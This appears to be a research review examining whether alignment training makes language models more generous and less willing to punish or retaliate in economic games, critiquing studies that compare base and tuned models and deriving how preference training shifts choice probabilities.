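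### Do tuned models return more kindness?

None of these results measures positive reciprocity as the difference between how a model treats a kind partner and a neutral one. Teo comes closest by telling models how much the other players would contribute and recording how much the models then contributed. For each extra token from the others, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed roughly 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more, similar to people who cooperate conditionally, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model contributed only 0.1 to 0.2 more. This increase combines rewarding generous partners with giving less to stingy ones, and Teo does not compare it between base and tuned versions.

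Liu and colleagues' trust game should be more informative, but they report only an average over all the players. One investor decides whether to give up 10 points. If it does, each of two trustees receives 10, 15 or 20 points, depending on the setting. At the same time, each trustee states whether it would return part of that sum if the investor gives up the points. The average therefore combines the investor's trust with the trustees' willingness to return points.

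The game totals still limit how often trustees in the Nemotron-Cascade lineage could have agreed to return points. Subtracting the five-game totals from the six-game totals gives the trust game's cooperation rate, which with forty rounds visible is 97% for the base model and 39% after RLHF. The investor's decisions count for a third of each rate. The base trustees must therefore have agreed to return points at least 95% of the time, even if the base investor always invested. The RLHF trustees agreed at most 59% of the time, a limit they would reach only if the RLHF investor never invested.

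The same calculation for single decisions gives at least 55% for the base trustees and at most 36% for the RLHF trustees. In this lineage, training up to and including RLHF made trustees less likely to return an investment, even before any history of bad treatment could have affected their decisions. If alignment training generally produced generous returns, we would expect the opposite.

The fall could come from weaker positive reciprocity, less generosity towards everyone, or the loss of a base model's preference for one label. Liu and colleagues did not include a neutral partner, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

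## Does fine-tuning make models less willing to punish?

A literature search found no experiment that answers this question directly. Such an experiment would give the base, SFT and preference-trained versions of one model unfair ultimatum splits or the chance to pay to punish. The claim that alignment training made models reluctant to punish depends on comparing these versions. GPT-4o had a low punishment rate as a victim in Li and Shirado's games, for example, but that result describes the model after training and doesn't show how its base model would have played.

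Two experiments come close to testing whether fine-tuning makes models less willing to punish. Liu and colleagues tested all three versions in several lineages, but none of their seven games lets a player reject an offer or pay to reduce someone else's payoff. Shapira and colleagues gave bargaining games to many pairs of base and tuned models, but they scored how well each model predicted people's decisions, which may not reflect how often the model itself would reject an offer.

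Studies that test only tuned models give more examples of the pattern but don't explain it. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fitted Fehr and Schmidt's model to several tuned models and found that they generally showed a stronger aversion to being ahead than people do, and a weaker aversion to being behind. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for Google's Gemma, which accepted any positive offer. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs* (2025), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted at least 80% of offers in nearly every condition. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano accepted as few as 30% in some conditions, but the proposers in those conditions were instructed to hold selfless beliefs, so its rejections may not have been punishment for stinginess.

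### Early evidence against the claim

The closest study to a comparison of base and tuned models is several years old, and it goes against the claim. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) collected 786 short stories structured like economic games, some written by people and others by a language model. Each story ended in a multiple-choice question about what a character should do. They gave these questions to GPT-3 models of several sizes, both ordinary models and "instruct" models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

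Larger instruct models recommended rejecting stingy offers more often than smaller ones did, and were more likely to recommend a punishment that matched the offence rather than a harsh or lenient one. Size made little difference among models without instruction tuning. Chan and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning plays a crucial role. If this training simply made models lenient, the larger instruct models should not have recommended rejection more often.

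The evidence is weak, however, because Chan and colleagues' version of the ultimatum game does not measure costly punishment. A receiver who rejects an offer gets nothing, but the proposer keeps their share, which economists call an impunity game. Rejection is then a protest, perhaps a refusal to accept an inferior status, but it does not punish the proposer. Chan and colleagues changed the rule because they could not write convincing stories in which the proposer lost their share too. The punishment stories have a different limitation, since their options vary in severity but not in how much the punisher gives up.

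A flat trend among the ordinary models also doesn't show how often they recommended rejection. They might have recommended it in 10% of cases at every size, or in 60%, and random answers would also produce a flat trend. The result therefore shows that size mattered more in the instruct series, but not that tuning raised the rejection rate of any particular model.

Free-form advice seemed more lenient. Chan and colleagues held nine conversations about punishment with text-davinci-003, one of the later instruct models, and it initially recommended the lenient option in seven of them. Nine conversations covering only three stories are too few to overturn the multiple-choice results, but they suggest that a model can choose proportionate punishment from a list of options and still recommend leniency in free-form advice.

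Another early experiment found that a tuned model could closely reproduce how people reject low offers. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) described a $10 ultimatum game between two named people and had the model complete a sentence about the responder's decision. They used 10,000 pairs of names and every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10. With text-davinci-002, responders almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, much as people do. Smaller models, which had also been instruction-tuned, accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer, so tuning alone did not make a model sensitive to unfairness.

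Aher and colleagues asked the model to predict what Ms. Huang or Mr. Wagner would do. Their result shows that the model could still predict how people treat unfair offers after instruction tuning, but not that it would reject such offers when playing for itself.

### Punishment in Teo's public goods game

Teo included costly punishment by letting players assign punishment points in one version of the public goods game. The published results cover only instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, and the prompts for base models are only about contributions. The experiment therefore does not show whether tuning changed how models use punishment.

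In the table, a positive targeting slope means that players who contributed more also received more punishment. The last column gives the correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it handed out in the next.

| Model size (parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Targeting slope | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
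| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

The option to punish raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the models were already contributing 8 to 16 of their 20 tokens without punishment. None could have contributed 12 more, and the 7-billion-parameter model could have added only 4.4. However, this limit cannot explain why contributions fell at every model size.

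These changes don't measure willingness to punish. Contributions could stay low because nobody punishes, punishers target the wrong players, or players ignore the threat. Teo doesn't report the most important figure here, which is how often the models punished.

Several models did punish, but those with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave more punishment to players who contributed more to the group. Only the 32-billion-parameter model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. Some people also punish high contributors, more so in some societies than in others. Teo treats the models' pattern as provisional because it changes with model size and with the wording of the prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter model it also reverses within the game, with a slope of −0.54 in the first round and 0.54 over all ten rounds.

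Punishing generous players gives everyone a reason to contribute less, but this cannot fully explain why contributions fell. They fell most with the 3-billion-parameter model, which had almost no tendency to single out high or low contributors for punishment.

Teo also interprets the near-zero correlations in the last column as a lack of retaliation between rounds, but the prompt offers a simpler explanation. The published punishment question lists what each player contributed in the current round and doesn't mention any earlier punishment. If every round used this question, the models had no reminder that anyone had punished them, and even a vengeful player would have produced a correlation near zero. Punishing a player who contributed little is also closer to the negative reciprocity at issue than taking revenge for an earlier punishment.

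The models may also have punished more than the data show, since Teo's program counted unreadable answers as zero punishment.

### Rewards and punishments in the same game

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models choose between rewarding and punishing. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, adapting a 2006 experiment with people by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. Each round had three steps:

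1. Each player joined one of two groups. Members of the sanctioning institution could later reward and punish one another, while members of the other group could not.
2. Each player received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members.
3. Members of the sanctioning institution saw one another's contributions and received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment removed three.

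The players' labels changed every round, so players could respond to what someone had just contributed but not to what that player had done in earlier rounds.

The table gives averages over the game, except the human figure for joining, which comes from the final rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define a free-rider as a player who contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Joined the sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward | Free-riders |
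|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | Near 0% by the end |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
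| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |

People punished about five times for every three rewards. Every model rewarded more than it punished, and three of the four ordinary models punished very little relative to how much they rewarded. The reasoning models contributed less, and most of them used punishment for a larger share of their responses, although o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were each run only once.

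These low ratios of punishments to rewards are weaker support than they first appear for the reputation of tuned models as generous and forgiving, because a model that rewards a lot can have a low ratio even if it punishes often. If one model hands out 100 rewards and 10 punishments, and another hands out 10 rewards and 8 punishments, their ratios are 0.1 and 0.8, although the first model punishes more. This could reconcile the reasoning models' higher ratios with their lower rates of second-party punishment in Li and Shirado's games.

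Some groups also had more free-riding to punish than others. The ordinary models produced no free-riders, so their low ratios don't show how they would treat one. GPT-4o and o3-mini at medium effort make a better comparison, because neither had free-riders, nearly all of their players joined the sanctioning institution, and their average contributions were fairly close. GPT-4o's ratio was zero and o3-mini's was 0.71, so a shortage of free-riders can't explain all of the differences in ratio.

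The ratio can also change without any change in training. The three o3-mini results come from one model at three reasoning settings, and its ratio rose from 0.22 at low effort to 0.88 at high effort. The amount of reasoning before an answer may therefore greatly affect the ratio, although a single run at high effort isn't enough to establish a trend.

The payoffs are another reason to prefer rewards. A reward moves one token from one player to another, so the group loses nothing. Each token spent on punishment also removes three from the target, so the group loses four. A model that maximized only the group's total would avoid punishment unless it expected contributions to rise enough to make up the loss. Written explanations from the groups that became more cooperative often mentioned fostering cooperation. This is consistent with maximizing the group's total, but the explanations may not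 reveal what determined the choice.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues show that several tuned models enforced cooperation mainly through rewards, whereas people mainly used punishment. They did not test base models, so their results cannot show whether alignment training caused the difference.

### Withdrawal can rise while punishment falls

Liu and colleagues measured withdrawal across training stages, if only indirectly, and found that tuned checkpoints lost more cooperation than base models as the visible history grew. This does not establish that fine-tuning makes models more punitive, because withdrawal may not be a weaker form of costly punishment. The two have opposite effects on a player's own payoff, so training could easily change them in different ways.

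The payoffs in Li and Shirado's games show how. Let *w* be the value that a model places on one of its partner's points, compared with one of its own. A positive *w* means goodwill, a negative *w* means spite, and zero means indifference. In the prisoner's dilemma, giving 100 points provides the partner with 200. In second-party punishment, the model pays 6 points to remove 30. Ignoring any effect on later rounds, the model should therefore act as follows:

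*Withdraw cooperation if 200w is less than 100, which means w is below 0.5*

*Pay to punish if −30w is more than 6, which means w is below −0.2*

An indifferent player withdraws, because keeping the points is profitable, but does not punish, because punishment is a pure loss.

Suppose a base model reacts inconsistently to a partner who has treated it badly. In half of the trials it is forgiving, with a *w* of 0.6, and neither withdraws nor punishes. In the other half it is vindictive, with a *w* of −0.3, and does both. Fine-tuning then makes it indifferent to such partners, with a *w* of zero in every trial, so its withdrawal rate rises from 50% to 100% and its punishment rate falls from 50% to zero. A researcher who measured only withdrawal would report that training made the model harsher, while one who measured only punishment would report that it made the model more lenient.

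Training against harmful behaviour could also separate the two, since a model might learn to avoid taking points from a partner without learning to avoid withholding them.

Rejecting an offer in a negotiation is different again, because it can be profitable. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small models trained to bargain, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded good deals. In the transcripts examined, explicit rejections made up 0–3% of the models' actions before training and became a regular part of their bargaining afterward. The share of messages containing firm phrases such as "final offer" rose from 2% to 43% in simulated job interviews, and the models usually remained courteous.

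This result shows that post-training doesn't always make models more accepting, and that a polite model doesn't have to give in easily. But rejecting an offer in a negotiation can lead to a better one, while rejecting the offer in a one-shot ultimatum game forfeits the money. Training models to get better deals could therefore make them reject more offers in negotiations and fewer in one-shot ultimatum games.

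### The missing experiment

Developers have already released most of what a direct test would need. Six of Liu and colleagues' seven lineages, all except DeepSeekMath, have a base model, an SFT checkpoint and a preference-trained checkpoint. None of these 18 checkpoints has more than 8 billion parameters, so the experiment would take fairly little compute.

Every checkpoint should play three games under three conditions:

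| Game | Unkind partner | Neutral partner | Control for random or fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Proposer chooses an 80–20 split | Computer draws an 80–20 split | Proposer chooses a 50–50 split |
| Second-party punishment | Partner chose not to give | Partner was unable to give | Partner gave |
| Sequential prisoner's dilemma | Partner defected | Chance decided that the partner would defect | Partner cooperated |

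As before, the difference between the unkind and neutral conditions measures negative reciprocity. Running all three games on the same checkpoints would show whether withdrawal and punishment move in opposite directions.

The last column helps distinguish models that punish unfairness from models that reject any offer. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, LLaMa 2 13B could calculate the payoffs correctly but rejected every offer. A test with only unfair offers would have ranked it as the harshest punisher. Because it rejected fair offers too, its behaviour looks more like a fixed answer than a response to unfairness.

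Testing a range of offers between 50–50 and 99–1 would help locate where each checkpoint starts to reject them. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a shorter alternative, a prompt for the smallest share of $100 the responder would accept. This works as a second measure, but decisions about particular offers are easier to check, since a single number from a base model could be either a considered minimum or an arbitrary one.

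The price of punishment should vary as well. In *Outraged AI* (2025), an observer watches one player divide 30 points with another and can then pay a random price between 0 and 9 points to punish the divider. Varying the price when the model is the victim would help explain why it declines to punish. A model that punishes for free but not for 6 points is protecting its own payoff, whereas a refusal to punish even for free must have another cause, such as forgiveness or an aversion to causing harm.

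The number of trials depends on the smallest change worth detecting. For a conventional test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the requirement for each checkpoint is approximately:

*Trials = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²*

Here *p* and *q* are the rejection rates before and after training. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% takes about 350 trials per checkpoint. Detecting a 10-point change in negative reciprocity takes more, because each checkpoint's score is the difference between two rates and includes the sampling error of both. In the worst case, when all the rates are near 50%, it takes about 800 trials per condition. Three conditions and 18 checkpoints would require about 43,000 short answers per game. With only 100 trials per condition, the number Li and Shirado used for each game, the test would reliably detect only changes of about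 28 points or more.

Establishing what fine-tuning usually does requires testing enough lineages, because more trials only make the result for each lineage more precise. In Liu and colleagues' one-shot games with two choices, the difference between preference-trained and SFT checkpoints had a standard deviation of 7 to 22 points across lineages. If the change in punishment had a standard deviation of 14 points, near the middle of that range, reliably detecting an average change of about 20 points would take six lineages, and detecting a 10-point change would take about 18. Shapira and colleagues list more than a hundred pairs of base and tuned models that could help, but many come from the same few families, and without an SFT checkpoint, researchers can't tell which stage of training caused a change.

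In released checkpoints, the apparent effect of preference training may also depend on the SFT model it started from. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains models along five paths. One stops after SFT, one adds DPO, one adds GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), and two add both in opposite orders. Balanced data in the earlier stages usually left the models without a strong preference before the final stage. Researchers could test for this dependence by using the same design with examples of forgiving and punishing responses, then giving every resulting model the three games. If DPO reduced costly punishment only when its preferred answers were forgiving, the effect would come from the content of the training data rather than from DPO itself.

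## Why do base models better predict people's choices in repeated games?

Base models predict people's choices in repeated games better than their tuned versions do, probably because post-training teaches a model to give good answers rather than to continue a record of what people did. Some researchers think retaliation is among the human behaviours lost in post-training. If so, the prediction experiments would be the broadest indirect evidence that alignment training weakens negative reciprocity. But they measure how well a model predicts other people's choices, and a model that predicts retaliation poorly may still retaliate when it plays the game itself.

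### Predicting a person and choosing for oneself

A model's choices can differ greatly from its predictions about other people, as GPT-4o's did in Lu and colleagues' experiment. In an earlier experiment, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players score only if they pick the same option but each prefers a different one. People often solve it by taking turns. GPT-4 failed to take turns with a program that alternated, even though it could predict the program's moves. It coordinated better when it was asked to predict the program's next move before choosing its own.

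Models can also predict variety in people's choices without varying their own. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), GPT-4 forecast the distribution of people's gifts in the dictator game. It correctly forecast three peaks, although its quantities were imprecise. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, its successor GPT-4o gave exactly half every time when playing for itself.

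The distinction between predicting a choice and making one is less clear for a base model, which only continues text. If the text is the record of a game, the probability of "reject" as the next word is both a prediction about the record and the nearest thing the model has to a choice. A tuned model may treat the same text as a request to decide what to do. If the two models give different probabilities, tuning may have changed how the model predicts people's behavior, or the tuned model may be choosing a move instead of predicting one.

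### How well the models predicted people

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart compared 120 base models with their tuned versions, which they call "aligned", on 10,050 human decisions. Most of the games come from a project by Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, which recruited 3,405 people online to play for real bonuses:

- In **bargaining**, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which may lose value with each round of delay.
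- In **negotiation**, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a price for a product.
- In **persuasion**, a seller who may know a product's quality sends a message, and the buyer decides whether to buy at a fixed price. They repeat this for 20 rounds.

The rest of the data comes from people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes for ten rounds.

For each human decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the models the game up to that point and recorded the probability they assigned to each possible answer. They then correlated each model's probabilities with what people did. Each pair of models could be compared once in each of the four types of game. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 comparisons and the lower one in 22.

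| Game | All rounds: base–tuned wins | First round only | Later rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Negotiation | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Persuasion | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81–13 | Too few distinct situations | Not reported as one figure |

The totals differ between columns because Shapira and colleagues dropped pairs separately for each analysis. They kept a pair only if both models put most of their probability on valid answers and at least one reached a correlation of 0.3. Without these requirements, base models still win more comparisons than they lose, 380 to 100, but the ratio falls from nearly 10 to 1 to just under 4 to 1. The requirements remove many pairs in which both models predict badly and the winner is nearly random.

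Prompt format does not explain the result either. Base models still won comparisons by about 5 to 1 when both models received the prompt in the same format. The advantage also held when Shapira and colleagues reversed the order of "accept" and "reject", told the models to value fairness or to maximise personal gain, or asked them to predict what a participant had decided. The prediction prompt matters most here because the original instructions address the model as a player ("You are playing as Bob"). If tuned models did badly only because they were choosing for themselves, asking for a prediction should have removed the gap.

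In the first round, however, tuned models did better, though their lead is clear only in bargaining. The first-round results for negotiation and persuasion could be due to chance. Tuned models also did better, by 57 to 14, on a separate set of 2,416 one-shot games with two players and two options each, and by 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries, which involve no other player. These results are evidence against the idea that post-training simply damages a model's knowledge of people, because such damage should have hurt its predictions everywhere.

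The one-shot result is less certain than it appears from the tally. In an appendix, every model's correlation with people's choices in these games lies between about −0.13 and 0.16. By that measure, neither type of model predicted choices well, and the two types performed almost equally across the listed pairs. The tally may come from a different scoring method, but the published tally and correlations are inconsistent with each other. The first-round bargaining result is therefore better evidence that base models' advantage depends on the history of play.

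### Is the missing ingredient retaliation?

Shapira and colleagues infer that alignment gives models a "normative" picture of behaviour. Raters approve of cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, so preference training shifts probability towards those answers and away from bluffing, retaliation and other things that people do but might not endorse. People have nothing to retaliate against in the first round, but in later rounds they respond to how the other player has treated them. A model that has lost this part of human behaviour then predicts their choices less accurately than a base model does.

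The explanation fits the timing well, but "normative" can mean either socially approved, as in forgiving a partner who defects, or prescribed by game theory. The two meanings conflict in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is socially approved but game theory prescribes defection.

Shapira and colleagues calculated a Nash equilibrium for each one-shot game, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Tuned models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models, and the tuned model was closer to it in 59 of 76 pairs. This is direct evidence that tuning shifts models' predictions towards textbook answers. Showing a shift towards kindness would require separate evidence, such as tuned models overestimating how often people cooperate.

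The timing has other explanations too. By the later rounds, the prompt contains several of the person's decisions, and someone who has rejected three offers is quite likely to reject a fourth. A base model could predict this by continuing the pattern, without representing whether the offers were fair. Post-training may weaken this tendency, because an assistant is supposed to answer the question rather than imitate the preceding text. Comparing both models with a rule that always predicts the person will repeat their last decision would show how much of the base model's advantage comes from continuing patterns.

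People's responses to a game's history also include habits unrelated to kindness or unkindness. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues found that the opening offer had a strong effect in bargaining. When a language model made the first offer to a person, the share it asked for correlated at 0.63 with its final earnings. When a person made the first offer to a language model, the correlation was only 0.18. They attribute the difference to anchoring, the tendency to judge later figures against the first one mentioned. Retaliation would work against this effect, because a greedy opening would provoke resistance. A base model might predict people well in later rounds because it has learned about anchoring rather than reciprocity, and the win counts would look the same in either case.

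The repeated prisoner's dilemma offers a cleaner test because a player can respond to a defection by withdrawing cooperation. Tuned models led by 20 to 12 in the first three rounds, but base models led by 93 to 23 in rounds four to seven and by 92 to 27 in rounds eight to ten. These counts, however, combine responses to defection with responses to cooperation. If tuned models fell behind only after a defection, retaliation would be the likely cause. If they fell behind as much after a partner cooperated, the problem would be more general, or would also include positive reciprocity.

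Even a proven loss of retaliation could not be assigned to preference training, because Shapira and colleagues had no checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning.

### Rejecting an offer in order to make one

Players in the bargaining game can gain by rejecting an offer, because whoever rejects it makes the next one. A rejection is therefore not necessarily punishment for an unfair offer, although bargaining looks like the game most relevant to punishment. The project collected no human data from single-round bargaining, in which a rejection would have ended the game.

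Suppose two players are dividing $1,000 and the responder's money loses 10% of its value each round. A purely selfish responder would reject an offer of $400 if they expected to get more than about $444 in the next round, since 90% of $444 is roughly $400. If the money does not lose value, rejecting an offer costs the responder nothing unless the players run out of rounds.

Base models' advantage was not consistently larger where delay was expensive, as it might have been if they were better at predicting costly punishment in particular. When the first proposer's money lost 20% of its value per round, base models won by 10 to 7, though only 17 pairs passed the filters, compared with 85 to 3 when it lost no value. When the other player's money lost 20% per round, they won by 76 to 4, compared with 73 to 9 when it lost no value.

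The opponents also limit what we can learn about retaliation from this data. Everyone in the three economic games played against Gemini-1.5-Flash, but they saw only a name and were not told it was a language model, so they may have treated it like a person. Participants in the two-choice games knew they might be facing a machine, which could have made them less inclined to take a defection personally. In both cases, the data records how people respond to an artificial partner. If Gemini rarely made insulting offers, the data would include few responses to them.

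### What a correlation leaves out

A tuned model could do worse in these comparisons by expecting too little rejection, too much rejection, or the right amount in the wrong cases. Correlation measures whether a model's probability of acceptance rises and falls with people's acceptance, regardless of the overall level of either.

Suppose people accept a low offer 30% of the time and an even split 90% of the time, and that both offers are equally common. One model predicts exactly those rates, and another predicts 85% and 95%. Both models' predictions have the same correlation with people's decisions, about 0.61. An experimenter who looked only at the correlations would rate the models equally, although the second predicts that people reject the low offer 15% of the time when they actually reject it 70% of the time.

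Something other than general leniency must therefore explain the reported losses. Several tuned models have clearly negative correlations in bargaining, meaning they gave acceptance a higher probability when people were less likely to accept. The correlation is 0.35 for the base version of Llama-3-70B and −0.36 for the tuned version, and 0.39 and −0.27 for those of Llama-3.1-70B. This may be because the people left in the later rounds are those who have been turning offers down, while the shrinking sum gives a sensible player more reason to settle. A model that bases its predictions on the money could then predict acceptance from people who keep refusing.

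The most direct evidence on punishment would be each model's average predicted acceptance rate for low offers, compared with people's actual rate. Shapira and colleagues' appendices list each model's correlations and its share of probability on valid answers, but not this average, which would be easy to calculate from the same probabilities. If people accepted 40% of the offers below a quarter of the money, and base models predicted 45% while tuned models predicted 70%, post-training would have made models underestimate rejection. If tuned models instead predicted 35%, they would overestimate rejection, which is the opposite of the popular account, at least for predictions.

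Win counts are also a poor guide to certainty when the models are related. The 120 pairs come from 23 model families, with 32 pairs from Qwen, and a few pairs share a base model. Models from one family learn from similar text and tend to succeed or fail together, so a statistical test that treats the pairs as independent will overstate confidence.

Grouping the pairs by family is a rough way to correct for this. In bargaining, before any filtering, the base model has the higher correlation in most pairs in 21 of 23 families. The exceptions are CodeLlama and SmolLM, where both versions mostly predicted poorly. The base models' advantage is also larger in bigger models, with a median difference in correlation of 0.22 below 3 billion parameters and 0.36 from 14 billion upwards. So the advantage is probably real and widespread, even though there are fewer independent results than pairs.

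### A wider test with a different score

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in a much larger dataset, using a measure that does respond to levels. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, they assembled Psych-201, which contains transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They tested models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families by measuring how much probability each gave to the response a person actually made.

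Their score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. When the person rejects, a model that gave rejection a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that gave it 5% scores 3.0. Unlike a correlation, this score penalises a model that consistently predicts too few rejections, but it penalises one that predicts too many in the same way.

Instruction-tuned models scored worse than their base models by an average of 0.11 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). The gap was 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are small. If the scores were normally distributed, a random base-model score would beat a random instruction-tuned score about 53% of the time. The base model still scored higher in almost every direct comparison, because even a small difference can decide most comparisons if it consistently favors the same model.

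The loss also grew over successive generations of Qwen's instruction-tuned models:

| Generation | Average loss after instruction tuning (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models improved over the same period, so the gap did not widen because newer models contain less information about people. Binz and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training are responsible. Their comparison cannot identify which changes, and more training on mathematics and programming is as plausible a cause as stronger preference training. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning, where retaliation plays little part.

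Binz and colleagues ran the main tests without a chat template. This did not put the tuned models at a disadvantage, since adding the template made their predictions worse.

### Leniency or overconfidence?

Too little variation in their answers cannot fully explain why tuned models fit people badly. Binz and colleagues counted how often each model's most likely answer matched the person's. If post-training only made models more deterministic, their most likely answers would stay the same, and so would the number of matches. Instead, the tuned models matched people less often.

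This check works well for the dataset as a whole, but it could miss a change in predicted punishment. Suppose people accept a certain offer 60% of the time, and a base model predicts 60% while a tuned model predicts 95%. "Accept" is the most likely answer for both models, so both match people in 60% of cases, even though the tuned model predicts far too few rejections. The probability-based score is worse for the tuned model (1.23, against 0.67 for the base model), but it doesn't show whether that model is lenient or merely overconfident.

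Offers that most people reject would distinguish overconfidence from leniency. If people accept an offer only 30% of the time, an overconfident model's prediction would move towards 0% and a lenient model's towards 100%. Researchers who want to know whether post-training has weakened a model's expectation of punishment should therefore look at those offers first.

Only seven of the 111 studies that Psych-201 adds to its predecessor, Psych-101, are classed as economic games. Two of the seven are the repeated games and the one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues also used, so the two papers' measurements of social behaviour partly overlap. The gap between base and tuned models appears in every category of experiment, including economic games, but an average over the whole collection mostly reflects learning, risk, language and memory.

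One of the seven is an experiment on punishment in public goods games. Binz and colleagues do not report a separate result for it, but the transcripts are available and could show whether base and tuned models differ in how much punishment they predict.

The paper also shows that further training does not have to make a model less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses from Psych-101, predicted people better than before on tasks it had not been trained on, with an average gain of 0.28 standard deviations. The effect of further training depends on what it rewards. By contrast, giving a model details about the participant, such as age, nationality and questionnaire results, barely changed the scores, by no more than 0.02 in either direction.

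### From predictions to the model's own reciprocity

A base model that predicts people's choices well has learned something about how people respond to one another over time. If it can anticipate when a person will turn down an offer or stop cooperating, then a gap in the pretraining text is unlikely to explain why a tuned version fails to retaliate. The tuned version may still have this knowledge after post-training, since a prompt can bring out knowledge that a model does not use by default, as GPT-4 showed in the Battle of the Sexes.

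Predictions can also affect play indirectly. If the only effect of post-training were to make models predict less rejection, they should offer less in the ultimatum game, because a low offer would seem safer. Tuned models are instead known for generous offers. If a tuned model underestimates retaliation and still offers half, something else must explain the offer, such as a concern for fairness or a habit of splitting evenly.

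A model's score at predicting people's choices can't establish whether the model itself would punish. To find out whether training changed a model's predictions or its own behavior, researchers could ask each checkpoint to predict a typical participant's next move and to choose its own after a kind, a neutral and an unkind move. If predicted retaliation stayed the same from the base model to the tuned one while the model's own retaliation fell, post-training would have changed how the model acts without changing what it learned about people. If both fell, the model might be basing its predictions of other people on its own tendencies.

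## Can preference training produce this asymmetry?

Preference training could make a model give freely and seldom punish without erasing what it knows about retaliation, because the training changes how often the model chooses each answer. If raters usually prefer the kinder of two answers, regardless of what the partner has done, training on their preferences would both increase giving and reduce punishment. This is the best argument for attributing the asymmetry to alignment training. The mathematics is sound, but the assumption about raters is much less certain.

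### How a reward changes a model's choices

In RLHF, developers reward a model for answers that raters would approve of and penalise it for moving away from its starting point. Let *p(y)* be the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*, and let *r(y)* be the reward for that answer. Training looks for new probabilities *q(y)* that make this total as large as possible:

*Total = sum over all answers of q(y) × [r(y) − β × ln(q(y) ÷ p(y))]*

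The first part is the average reward. The second is the penalty, and β sets its strength. To find the best *q*, define a set of target probabilities:

*t(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z*

Here *Z* is the number that makes the target probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this definition gives *r(y) = β × ln(t(y) ÷ p(y)) + β × ln Z*. When we substitute that into the total, the *p(y)* terms cancel:

*Total = β × ln Z − β × sum of q(y) × ln(q(y) ÷ t(y))*

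*Z* does not depend on *q*. The remaining sum measures how far *q* is from *t*. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical, so the best choice is *q = t*. Training that reaches this optimum therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model.

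With only two possible answers, the rescaling drops out:

*New odds = old odds × exp(reward gap ÷ β)*

Suppose the kinder answer gets 1 more unit of reward and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of the kinder answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that shared in 50% of trials before training would share in 88% after it. If the model rejected 40% of stingy offers before training, and raters see acceptance as the kinder answer, it would reject 8% afterward.

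Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common way of turning comparisons into rewards, a reward gap of 1 means raters choose the kinder answer about 73% of the time. Preference training can thus turn a moderate majority among raters into nearly uniform behaviour in the language model.
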